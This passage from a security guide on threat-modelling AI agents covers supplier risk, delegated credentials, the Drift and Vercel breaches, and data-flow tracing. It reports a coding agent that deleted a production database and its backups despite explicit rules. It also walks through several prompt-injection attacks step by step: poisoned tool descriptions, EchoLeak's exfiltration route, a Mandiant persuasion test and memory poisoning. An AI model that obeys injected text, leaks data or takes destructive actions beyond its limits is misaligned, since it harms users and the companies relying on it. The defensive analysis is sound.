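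Models can change in a similar way. Some suppliers offer both a dated version and a general name that moves to newer models, so a company that uses the general name may get a different model without changing anything. The dated version is easier to control, though suppliers eventually retire old models. Either way, the team can keep a fixed set of tests, including some malicious instructions, and run them on a schedule and after each announced change. Model output varies from run to run, so a single different answer proves little, but a clear shift over repeated runs is a reason to investigate.

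Connectors give more visible warnings. The harness or a gateway can hold a list of approved tools and refuse everything else, which blocks new actions until their owner has reviewed them. If the code-hosting company adds a tool for merging pull requests, the coding agent cannot use it until the development lead approves it. The review should also cover combinations. OpenAI gives the example of pairing access to sensitive data with a tool that sends messages outside the company, which creates a path for disclosure even if each is acceptable alone.

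A tool can also become dangerous while its name stays the same, because the harness puts each tool's description into the prompt. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with an MCP server that at first offered a harmless tool for random facts. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced its description with hidden instructions about a separate, genuine WhatsApp tool. The agent then used the WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to the attacker. The researchers tested this only on their own set-up, but it shows that a malicious description can do harm even if the agent never calls the tool it belongs to.

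The retailer can defend against this by storing a hash of every approved description and blocking the tool when the hash changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, since models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Neither measure detects a remote tool whose code changes while its description stays the same. To limit the harm from such a change, the retailer has to restrict what the tool receives and what the agent can do with its answer.

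### Which changes should reopen the threat model

The team should reopen the threat model when a change affects what can influence the agent, what it can do or who controls it. A routine fix to a pinned package can go through the normal update process, since a full review after every update would soon exhaust the reviewers.

| Change | How the team can notice it | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
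| New model or model version | Supplier notice, scheduled tests | Threats rated unlikely because the old model resisted them |
| New tool, write action or destination | Comparison with the approved tool list | New routes from untrusted text to harmful actions |
| Altered tool description | Comparison of hashes | Instructions that could reach the model through it |
| Wider data access or a stronger credential | Access-management records | The worst harm the agent could do |
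| Fewer approvals or longer unattended runs | Change requests, harness settings | How far an error could go before a person sees it |
| New harness, host or operator | Deployment records | Isolation, logging and division of responsibility |
| Supplier breach or new subcontractor | Contract notice, security news | Whether the affected part ran, and which secrets it could read |

Several rows depend on the supplier telling the customer about a change. Where the supplier has no duty to do so, the team should assume the change can happen unannounced and choose controls that work without notice.

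### What to ask suppliers for

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (NIST SP 800-161) describes how to assess suppliers, write security requirements into contracts and extend those requirements to subcontractors. Its current revision dates from 2022, before companies widely used agents based on language models. The process still suits an agent's suppliers, but the customer has to add questions about prompt injection and changes in model behaviour. OpenAI lists NIST's newer AI Agent Standards Initiative among the efforts to extend existing frameworks to agents.

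Most large suppliers can provide an audit report such as SOC 2, in which an independent auditor examines a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. The customer should check that the report includes the agent service and not only the supplier's older products. A good report gives evidence about controls such as staff access and backups, but not about how the agent responds to a malicious email.

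AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It combines a review of the supplier's controls with technical testing of the agent. A certificate shows that an outside party examined a particular product against a published list of requirements. It cannot cover the connectors, data and permissions that a customer adds afterwards. The company also has an agent insurance business, which gives it a reason to care about losses but also a commercial interest in wide adoption.

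Suppliers may offer their own test results, often as the share of prompt-injection attempts that succeeded. The customer should ask which model version and tools the supplier tested, who designed the attacks and whether the attackers could adapt after a failure. A low success rate for a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence that the agent will resist an attacker who keeps trying. The most useful results are those the customer can reproduce with the agent configured as it will be used.

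Contracts should state how soon the supplier must report an incident and what counts as one, including harmful actions that an agent took with valid permissions. LiteLLM's public notice is a good model for the content of these reports. It listed the affected versions, the hours of exposure, the ways a customer could have received those versions, and the installations that were safe. With these details, a customer can act on the notice the same day, though requiring them in a contract does not guarantee that the supplier will detect the breach.

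The duty should continue after the first notice. Aqua disclosed the original Trivy incident and replaced credentials on 1 March, but 18 days later the attackers used access that the replacement had missed. A customer should ask for confirmation that every old credential has stopped working, and keep its own restrictions on the component until it receives that confirmation.

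## Mapping whom the agent acts for and who trusts it

An old credential stays dangerous as long as any system accepts it, so the team needs to know which systems do. The inventory lists the support agent's database key, but not whose request started the agent's work or which people and programs will act on what it tells them. An authority map records those relationships.

### Drawing the map

The team begins with one task and records who can start it, which identity the agent then uses, what the agent passes to tools and sub-agents (other agents that do part of the work), and who acts on the results. OpenAI lists four questions that an access request should answer: who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits, and how another system can verify all this. These questions work well as labels for each link on the map.

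A map of the retailer's support agent might contain these links:

| Link | What the receiving side checks | What the link allows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to agent | The sender's email address | Starting a task |
| Agent to order database | The agent's database key | Reading any customer's orders |
| Agent to courier's tool | The retailer's key | Looking up any of the retailer's parcels |
| Agent to mail server | The agent's mailbox token | Emailing anyone in the retailer's name |
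| Agent's ticket note to refund agent | Nothing | A refund, if the note reads "identity verified" |

The map shows some weaknesses that a list of components would not. Anyone who can send an email can start a task, and a sender can forge an address. The database link allows far more access than any single request needs. The link to the refund agent involves no credential, so an access-management tool would probably not list it. Yet a fraudster who can influence the support agent's note could obtain a refund, even though the retailer never gave the support agent a refund tool.

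The map must also distinguish authentication, authorisation and accountability. As OpenAI defines them, authentication establishes what is running, authorisation determines what it may do, and accountability preserves the evidence needed to investigate it or revoke its access. The order database could authenticate the support agent correctly and still release the wrong customer's address if nobody had limited the lookup to one customer. The log could also name the right agent but omit the customer whose email prompted the lookup. OpenAI recommends audit records that connect the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its effect.

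### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the confused deputy in a 1988 paper of that name. His example was a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also tell the compiler where to write debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

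The user never had the right to change the billing file. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the system that hosted it, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. Under that design, the user would have had to pass the compiler permission to write to the file along with its name, and the user didn't have that permission.

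The support agent has the same problem when it uses its own database key to look up an order number that a customer supplies. The retailer could apply Hardy's remedy by giving the lookup tool a token that covers only the signed-in customer's orders. An agent is easier to mislead than a compiler because prompt injection can change both the action it requests and the target.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the idea to the hypothetical procurement agent mentioned earlier. Their full scenario also shows how the agent came to have so much power:

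1. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. It evaluates these permissions only at deployment.
2. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions implicitly.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and thereby inherits the agent's excessive rights.
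4. With carefully crafted requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off.
5. The audit logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection.

Stronger authentication of the agent would not stop the fourth step, because the payment request really does come from the procurement agent. The payment system would need to check whose purchase it was and whether that person was allowed to approve it. The tool's "low-risk" rating is also misleading because it describes only what the tool itself does. An authority map would show that the tool can influence an agent with access to payments.

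### Three ways to give an agent credentials

The harm a confused deputy can do depends on the credential it uses, which also determines what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

| Credential | What a thief gains | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own token | Everything the token permits, possibly across several services, until it expires or someone revokes it | The user, as if that person had acted |
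| A shared service account | Everything that any agent using the account needs, for all of their users | The account, but not which agent acted or for whom |
| A short-lived token for one agent, user and task | The rights for that task, until the token expires | The agent, user and task, if the receiving system records them |

When an agent uses the user's own token, the receiving system applies the user's normal limits, so a junior employee without payroll access cannot use the agent to read the payroll. But a misled agent can do anything the token permits, and an investigator may be unable to tell the agent's actions from the employee's.

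A shared service account is simple to set up and works for overnight jobs, when no user is present. It is the design closest to Hardy's compiler, since the account must hold enough rights for every request it might serve. If someone steals the account's key, the company can't revoke the thief's access without cutting off every agent that uses the account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys when organisations keep them static, share them between agents or protect them poorly. OpenAI advises companies to avoid long-lived and shared credentials for agents.

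Issuing a token for a single task limits the damage if the token is stolen or the agent is tricked into misusing it. However, if the token only names the agent, anyone who copies it can use it. To make a stolen copy useless, the receiving system must also require proof that the sender holds the agent's private key. Even then, an attacker who controls the running agent can keep requesting new tokens in its name.

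Some outside services accept only a broad, long-lived key. For these, the company can keep the key in a gateway that checks the agent's narrow token before forwarding a call. The key never reaches the agent, so malicious text cannot make the model reveal it. The gateway then becomes a valuable target, so it belongs on the map too.

### Delegated rights should only shrink

Token exchange is the usual way to produce narrow tokens. It extends OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users approve an app's access to an account. When a user starts a task, the company's token service issues a task token that identifies the user, the agent and the permitted purpose. Before calling a particular system, the harness sends the task token back to the service to request a narrower one. The service checks the request against its policy and issues a short-lived token that works only for that system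 and action.

The exchanged token can also record the chain of delegation. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) explains that the "act" field lists the parties acting for the user, and the "may_act" field restricts who may act for whom. But the standard doesn't narrow rights at each step, so a token can perfectly record who delegated to whom while every party in the chain holds the same broad rights. The company has to add its own rule to narrow them.

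Muruaga gives such a rule. A scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and X, the combinations of actions that may not occur in one session. When one party delegates to another, the system combines the first party's scope with the limits of the second party's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient gets only the rights that appear in both scopes, together with every prohibition that appears in either.

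Suppose a support supervisor at the retailer asks the agent to find the parcel for order 5512 and tell the customer where it is. The supervisor may read all orders, look up parcels, email customers and issue refunds. The task then passes through three delegations:

| Delegation | What the recipient's role permits | What the recipient gets for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor to support agent | Read orders, look up parcels, email customers | Read order 5512, look up its parcel, email its customer |
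| Support agent to tracking sub-agent | Look up parcels, cancel deliveries | Look up the parcel for order 5512 |
| Tracking sub-agent to courier's tool | Report parcel status | Report the status of one tracking number |

The refund right is dropped at the first delegation because the support agent's role does not include it. The tracking sub-agent can cancel deliveries elsewhere in the retailer's systems, but not here, because the support agent does not have that right to delegate. If the sub-agent followed a malicious instruction in an order note and tried to cancel the delivery, the gateway would refuse the call. The same principle applies to expiry, so no token in the chain should outlast the one it came from.

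Companies don't yet have an agreed standard for doing this with agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, "AI Agent Authentication and Authorization". OpenAI's August 2026 guide lists version 03 as an active individual draft, meaning it is its authors' work in progress and not an IETF standard. A team can borrow ideas from it, but a contract requiring suppliers to comply with it would depend on a text that may still change.

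### Permissions checked once and reused

Even a narrow right can outlast the reason for granting it. Suppose the harness starts at 9 a.m., checks whether the agent may change customer accounts, and stores the answer "yes". The retailer withdraws that right at 11 a.m. At 2 p.m., an attacker triggers an account change, and the harness allows it because it relies on the stored "yes".

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a stale "allow" decision. In their support-ticket scenario, it let the compromised scheduling component reach account functions that, they say, should have required verification on every request. The remedy is to check the current policy at each call, at least for consequential actions.

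Fresh checks do not help with a token that the receiving system accepts without consulting another system. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may not invalidate a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The team should therefore withdraw a right while the agent is running and confirm that the next call fails, then present a previously issued token directly to the receiving system to see whether it is still accepted.

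Checking every call need not cause serious delays. In Muruaga's tests on an idle machine, 99 percent of checks finished within 0.24 milliseconds, excluding network delays. Availability is a harder problem, because if the policy service fails, the harness must either stop the agent or let it continue unchecked. Stopping is the safer default for payments or account changes, while a stored answer that expires after a minute or so may be acceptable for a harmless lookup. How long the answer can be kept depends on how much damage the agent could do in that time.

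### What delegation papers prove and measure

Muruaga's first theorem states that the set of resources a delegate can affect never grows along a chain of delegation. The proof gives each resource r a harm score, blast(r), and each session a harm budget. A party p can affect only the resources in its scope whose score fits within its remaining budget:

BR(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_consumed(p)}

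An intersection cannot add a resource, so the scope cannot grow. The budget ceiling β_max cannot rise, and each delegate inherits what earlier parties have spent, so the remaining budget cannot grow either. The delegate's set therefore lies within its parent's.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful in practice because it shows what a company must enforce. Infrastructure outside the model has to compute each scope, and a sub-agent must not start with a fresh budget. The theorem does not guarantee that the possible harm is small, because if the task included the supervisor's full access to orders, every sub-agent whose role allowed it could hold the same access without violating the rule.

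A second theorem concerns combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external email. It assumes that every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of actions, that the company has banned one such pair for each outcome, and that the gateway checks actions one at a time. Under these assumptions, no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome. The guarantee therefore depends on the list of banned pairs being complete. On InjecAgent, a public set of attack cases, the complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9 percent succeeded. Even with the complete list, 60.4 percent of the 510 attempts at direct harm succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough.

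Muruaga also ran 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from another benchmark, AgentDojo. He simulated a model completely misled by an attacker by inserting the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. The success rate for data theft fell from 75–100 percent to zero in all four test domains, and the rate for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, fell from 90.5 to 12.1 percent.

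The controls also blocked legitimate work. In a separate test of 949 combinations, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. Muruaga tested his own system with rules written for each benchmark domain, so a company with less complete rules should expect weaker protection. He also acknowledges that an attacker can evade the ban on combinations by splitting the work across two sessions.

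Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, take a similar approach. Rights and budgets shrink with each delegation, and a sub-agent inherits any requirement for human approval. Their system intervened in 94.8 percent of events that violated policy and completed 86.9 percent of tasks. They evaluated it against their own policy rules rather than a public testbed, so these figures are better evidence of how consistently the system applies its rules than of how it would fare against a determined attacker.

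Both papers take working identity systems for granted. Tripathi and colleagues assume that authentication and basic authorisation are already in place, and Muruaga assumes that attackers cannot compromise the systems that manage keys and enforce policy. In the two breaches that follow, the attackers obtained valid tokens from a supplier.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For these connections, Drift held OAuth tokens that the customers' systems accepted.

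The attack began in Salesloft's GitHub account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that an attacker had access to the account between March and June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment, obtained customers' tokens and used them to read customer data. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or moved from there to AWS.

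Google's investigators describe the theft first-hand in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker exported large volumes of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for the data platform Snowflake. No flaw in Salesforce made this possible. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, an upper estimate of exposure rather than a count of confirmed thefts.

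Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. But Drift also held tokens for other services. On 9 August, the attacker had used tokens from the Drift Email integration to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this 19 days later, on 28 August, and reported that it had revoked those tokens. The investigators had relayed Salesloft's view on 26 August that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August they told all Drift customers to treat every connected token as potentially compromised.

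Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, revoked Drift's access only after an attacker had taken its data. According to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025), the attacker finished on 17 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce notified Cloudflare six days later. Cloudflare then disabled the Drift user account and removed all Salesloft software. It also searched the stolen records and found 104 of its own API tokens (keys that programs use to call its services), which would have kept working after Drift's access was revoked. It replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

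### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

In the second case, the affected company, the cloud host Vercel, had no contract with the supplier, Context.ai. Context.ai had released an AI Office Suite for consumers in June 2025, with agents that could act in a user's other applications. It reported on 19 April 2026 that at least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant these permissions for its corporate Google Workspace.

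Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. Context.ai identified and stopped unauthorised access to its AWS environment in March, hired a forensic firm and informed one customer. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the attacker had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker read environment variables (settings that a hosted application loads when it runs) that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Some of these could still contain passwords or API keys. Vercel told customers to replace those secrets and warned that deleting a project would not make them safe.

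Vercel has disclosed only that the breach affected a limited subset of its customers and a small number of further accounts. It estimates that the compromise of Context.ai's app may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. Neither company's account gives the date the stolen token stopped working, so the time to revocation is unknown. The delay in recognising the theft is clearer, since Context.ai contained the intrusion in March and began warning users about their tokens in April.

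### Would an authority map have shown these paths?

A Drift customer could have mapped that an outside company held a token for its Salesforce records and what that token could read, which was the part of the path that mattered most to it. The customer could not have mapped how someone could get from Salesloft's GitHub account to the token store, because a customer cannot see inside its supplier's systems.

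SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) distinguishes access graphs from attack graphs. An access graph records separate permissions, such as a developer's right to read a code repository. An attack graph adds what someone could do with those permissions. For example, if the repository contains an AWS key, anyone who can read the code can also use the key. SpecterOps traces the attack path from a GitHub user to an AWS role, a Salesforce user and finally a Salesforce record, which may contain further secrets.

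This is useful as a method but weaker as an explanation of the breach. SpecterOps acknowledges that it filled gaps in the public record with informed speculation, including the AWS keys in the repositories. It also sells software that draws such graphs. Customers can still apply its principle that a dependency must be as trustworthy as whatever relies on it. If a supplier stores a token that gives access to the company's records, the supplier's cloud belongs inside the trust boundary around those records.

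At Vercel, a map built from the supplier list would have missed Context.ai, but one built from the permissions employees had granted in Google Workspace could have shown an outside app with broad access to a work account. The team would then have had to ask what else that account could open, including the employee's Vercel account and the systems behind it.

The contents of records are harder to map. Cloudflare's 104 tokens were in its Salesforce data, so a list of permissions would not have revealed them. A team needs to scan for secrets in any store that an outside agent can read, and either remove them or map the systems they give access to.

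For every token an outsider holds, the map should also show who inside the company can revoke it and how. A Drift customer could have disabled the Drift user in Salesforce without waiting for Salesloft, but only if someone had noticed the account behaving oddly. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to check the logs for unusual activity by that user. The attacker had deleted the query jobs, but the logs were intact.

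## Tracing data from untrusted sources to harmful actions

An authority map shows who has the right to make an agent act. The fraudster who typed a false order into the retailer's delivery notes had no such right, so the map would not show that route into the agent. To find it, the team has to trace data from every place an outsider can write, through the prompt, to every action that might do harm.

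### How to trace a path

The tracing has four steps:

1. List every source of text the agent reads, including tool responses, tool descriptions, stored memory and messages from other agents.
2. Label each source with everyone who can write to it.
3. Follow the text into the prompt, and from there into memory, tickets, files and other agents' prompts.
4. Mark each action the text could influence and each destination that data could reach.

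For the retailer's support agent, the first three steps might produce this table:

| Source | Who can write to it | Where the text goes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Anyone | The prompt, and memory if the agent saves a preference |
| Order number and price | The retailer's software | The prompt |
| Delivery note | Anyone who places an order | The prompt |
| Courier's tool description | The courier company | Every prompt, even if the agent never calls the tool |
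| Courier's tracking result | The courier company, and drivers who type comments | The prompt |
| Memory | The agent, and anyone whose text it reads | Prompts in later sessions |
| Tracking sub-agent's reply | The sub-agent, and anyone whose text it reads | The prompt |

In the second step, teams often mistakenly record who owns a system instead of who writes in it. The retailer owns the order database, but customers write the delivery notes. Labelling each field separately helps because the team may find that the agent doesn't need the risky one. Leaving the delivery note out of the lookup tool's results would block the fraudster's route with almost no effort.

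Untrusted text also stays untrusted after an agent rewrites it. If the support agent summarises a malicious email, the summary may repeat the email's instruction in new words, and a colleague who reads only the summary can't tell where the instruction came from. The same applies to a sub-agent's reply.

The fourth step needs only one list of actions for the whole agent, because all the sources end up in the same prompt and any of them might influence any action. The support agent can look up orders, query the courier, email anyone, save a memory and add a note to a ticket. Adding a ticket note extends the path to the refund agent, so a delivery note could lead to a refund.

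Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, recommends writing each path as a concrete story and asking at every step what could go wrong, which control would stop it and what happens if that control fails. He developed the method after finding that reviewing components separately missed attacks that ran through several of them.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and messages. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this data by sending an employee an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the path from Aim's account:

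1. The attacker worded the email as a routine request to its human recipient. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection did not flag it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material.
3. Following the email's instructions, the model placed sensitive data inside the web address of an image. Microsoft's filter removed external links written in the usual format but missed a less common one.
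4. The employee's chat window tried to load the image automatically. It accepted only approved domains, but one of them belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. That service delivered the data to the attacker's server.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so a reviewer who looked only at its tools would have found no way for the data to leave. Schneider shows how a conventional review could have approved every part, because the mailbox checks who logs in, the retrieval system filters its inputs, and the connectors have lists of permitted actions. He overstates slightly when he says every step worked as designed, since the link filter plainly had a gap. A reviewer might still have rated that gap minor, because on its own it produced a link that somebody had to click.

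*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave the vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both entries state that an attack needs no user interaction, although the employee did have to use Copilot as normal. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published its findings in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but no company is known to have lost data through it.

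*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot vulnerability from February 2024 in which a malicious email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user had to click that link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak later used much the same route through the mailbox and the model, but the data left through a different channel. Suppliers tend to close the channel a researcher reported, so a customer should record the whole path and check whether data can still leave another way.

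The exit may also be outside the customer's network. In a similar demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers hid instructions in an email that made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which was connected to a Gmail account, send inbox data to an outside address. The supplier's servers sent the request, so the customer's browser and endpoint logs might not have recorded it. When a supplier runs the agent, the team should note for each exit whose network the data leaves from and who could detect the transfer.

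### The Mandiant repository test

A list of approved domains can also be too coarse. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a Mandiant security assessment in which testers targeted a company's internal assistant for managing code repositories and build pipelines. They persuaded it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository they controlled. Because GitHub was an approved domain, the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal repositories and push them to the testers' account.

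The company probably hosted its own code on GitHub, as the testers did, or at least had a good reason to allow the domain. A data map should therefore record the account or repository a tool can write to, since "github.com" covers the company's repositories and everyone else's.

Tighter limits on the assistant's own GitHub credentials could have reduced what it could read, but the push used a credential that the testers supplied for the outside account. A gateway that adds the company's credentials itself and rejects any others would have blocked the push.

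The report describes one successful test but not the number of attempts, so it doesn't show how often such persuasion works. The testers also seem to have interacted with the assistant directly, which makes them more like an insider or someone using a stolen account than a stranger sending email.

### Memory poisoning

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar distinguishes four levels of injection by how far the injected text can spread. The text may affect only the current session, persist in the agent's memory, pass to another agent in a message, or reach any agent that reads a shared store. He compares a poisoned memory to a backdoor that opens in every session.

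Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* describes an attack that the security company's researchers demonstrated on an OpenClaw agent. A user without special privileges sent the agent a series of ordinary chat messages, and the agent gradually filled its long-term memory with notes that treated this user as trustworthy. It then ran a fake "system update" that gave the researchers control of the host machine. The agent had refused the same command before they altered its memory, so a test with a fresh memory would have made it seem safe.

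Businesses already use a milder version as marketing. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts and doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their recommendations. An employee who later asks an affected assistant to compare suppliers would have little reason to suspect the answer.

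McKerchar recommends treating every write to memory as a security event and logging it. The log is more useful if each entry records the source of the information. The retailer could then delete everything the support agent learned from a fraudster's emails without erasing other customers' preferences. It could also prevent text from outside the company from becoming a standing instruction.

### The three-property test and the Rule of Two

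Tracing every path takes time, and two short tests can identify the agents that need it most urgently.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data from any agent that combines three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He counts tools that load an image or show the user a link as external communication, because they can carry stolen data just as email can.

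A single connector may have all three properties. Willison cites GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues written by strangers, read private repositories, and create pull requests that revealed the repositories' contents. He recommends removing one of the properties. He distrusts products that claim to catch most attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

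Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this test. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

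The main difference is the addition of "change state", which covers deleting a file or making a payment. Willison (2025) welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* because his own test deals only with stolen data.

Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. It might browse the web, then open internal systems after the harness has permanently disabled communication. By then the prompt may contain malicious text and private data, but the agent can't send the data out. Memory complicates this. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page on Monday and saves a note about it. On Tuesday, a new session with no web access loads the note along with private data and an email tool. Tuesday's session has all three properties, even though each session seems to have only two, because the note is an untrustworthy input.

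### Applying the tests to three agents

The table shows both tests applied to an email assistant, the retailer's coding agent and an internal search agent. The coding agent reads customers' bug reports and one private repository, runs in a container without internet access, and opens draft pull requests inside the company. The search agent finds passages in company documents, some of which came from suppliers.

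| Agent | Three-property test | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant that reads, deletes and sends mail | All three | All three |
| Email assistant that reads and deletes mail but cannot send it | Two | All three |
| Coding agent | Two | All three |
| Search agent that answers in plain text | Two | Two |
| Search agent whose chat window loads images | All three | All three |

The tests give different results for the email assistant that cannot send mail. It passes Willison's test because an attacker has no way to get data out of it. But a malicious email could still instruct it to delete a bank's fraud warning before anyone reads it. The Rule of Two covers this risk because deletion changes state.

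They also disagree about the coding agent. Its draft pull requests stay inside the company, so the agent has no external communication. But the drafts change the repository, so the Rule of Two requires supervision, which a developer provides by reviewing each one. This works only if nothing acts on the draft before the review. Some build pipelines automatically run the code in every new pull request, and a pipeline with internet access and stored secrets could leak them before the developer opens the draft.

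Meta's hypothetical coding agent avoids the problem by filtering out data from untrusted authors. The retailer could do the same, but its agent could then no longer read the customer bug reports it exists to handle. A coding agent that can browse the web is at greater risk. Willison describes a demonstration against Google's Antigravity coding tool in which instructions hidden in an online guide made the agent collect credentials and code, then send them out through a second agent that controlled a browser.

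The search agent has no tool for sending anything, so a team could easily leave its chat window's image loading out of the inventory, which would change the result of both tests. Even the plain-text version can do harm that neither test covers. A supplier might hide a sentence in its proposal telling the agent to rank that supplier first, and a buyer might then sign a poor contract. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover misleading answers and classes them as a lower-consequence outcome, but that may not hold for a large purchase.

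Meta's diagram marks agents as safe if they combine untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state but have no private data. Willison, posting as simonw in an online discussion, objected that such agents can still do harm. If the retailer had an agent that read public reviews and updated public product pages, a malicious review could make it wipe the pages without revealing any secret.

Meta could reply that the retailer's live website is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. Its example of a safe agent with only the other two works in a test environment, where an attack would have no meaningful effect. But then almost any system worth changing is sensitive, and the rule just means that an agent that reads untrusted text shouldn't change anything important without supervision. That rule is sound, but a team that took the diagram literally could miss it.

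Both tests cover only attacks, so they also miss the agent's own mistakes. A Check Point bulletin reports that a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted a company's production database and its backups despite explicit safety rules. An agent that reads only trusted text can do the same, and it would pass both tests because it has only two of the properties they count. A team should treat a failed test as a serious warning, but it still needs to trace what the agent can destroy if the agent passes.

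### Labels that follow the data

Both tests assess an agent by what it could combine, whereas information-flow tracking checks what it has combined by the time it tries to act. Software outside the model labels each piece of data and works out a new label whenever the agent combines pieces.

A simple label has two parts: the people who may read the data, and whether an outsider could have influenced it. When two pieces of data enter the same prompt, the harness combines their labels:

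combined label = (readers₁ ∩ readers₂, the lower of trust₁ and trust₂)

Only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece was.

Suppose a buyer at the retailer asks an assistant to answer an email from a packaging supplier. The assistant also opens an internal note stating the highest price the retailer will pay.

| Data | Who may read it | Trust |
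|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Buying team, supplier | Untrusted |
| Internal price note | Buying team | Trusted |
| Prompt containing both | Buying team | Untrusted |

The assistant now tries to reply to the supplier, but the harness blocks the reply because the supplier is not among the permitted readers. It would have allowed the reply if the assistant had read only the email. The harness also blocks the assistant from placing an order, since the retailer's policy requires trusted data for purchases. The assistant can still write a summary for the buying team, and the summary keeps the untrusted label. The harness applies these rules whether or not the email contains an attack or the model notices one.

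But the harness also blocks honest replies. The buyer may want to offer a price well below the limit, and the harness can't distinguish that offer from a leak, so someone with the authority to release the information has to read and approve the draft. The problem grows in a long session because each document the assistant opens can only shrink the list of readers or lower the trust, and after an hour the assistant may be unable to send anything to anyone.

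Shorter sessions help, and so does labelling each value separately instead of the whole prompt, as CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design described earlier, does. With separate labels, a delivery date copied from the supplier's email could go back to the supplier even though the assistant had also read the price note. But an action can reveal a secret without copying it. If the supplier's email contained an instruction to answer "yes" when the limit is above a certain figure, a "yes" would disclose something about the price, so the software has to label the answer according to everything that affected the choice.

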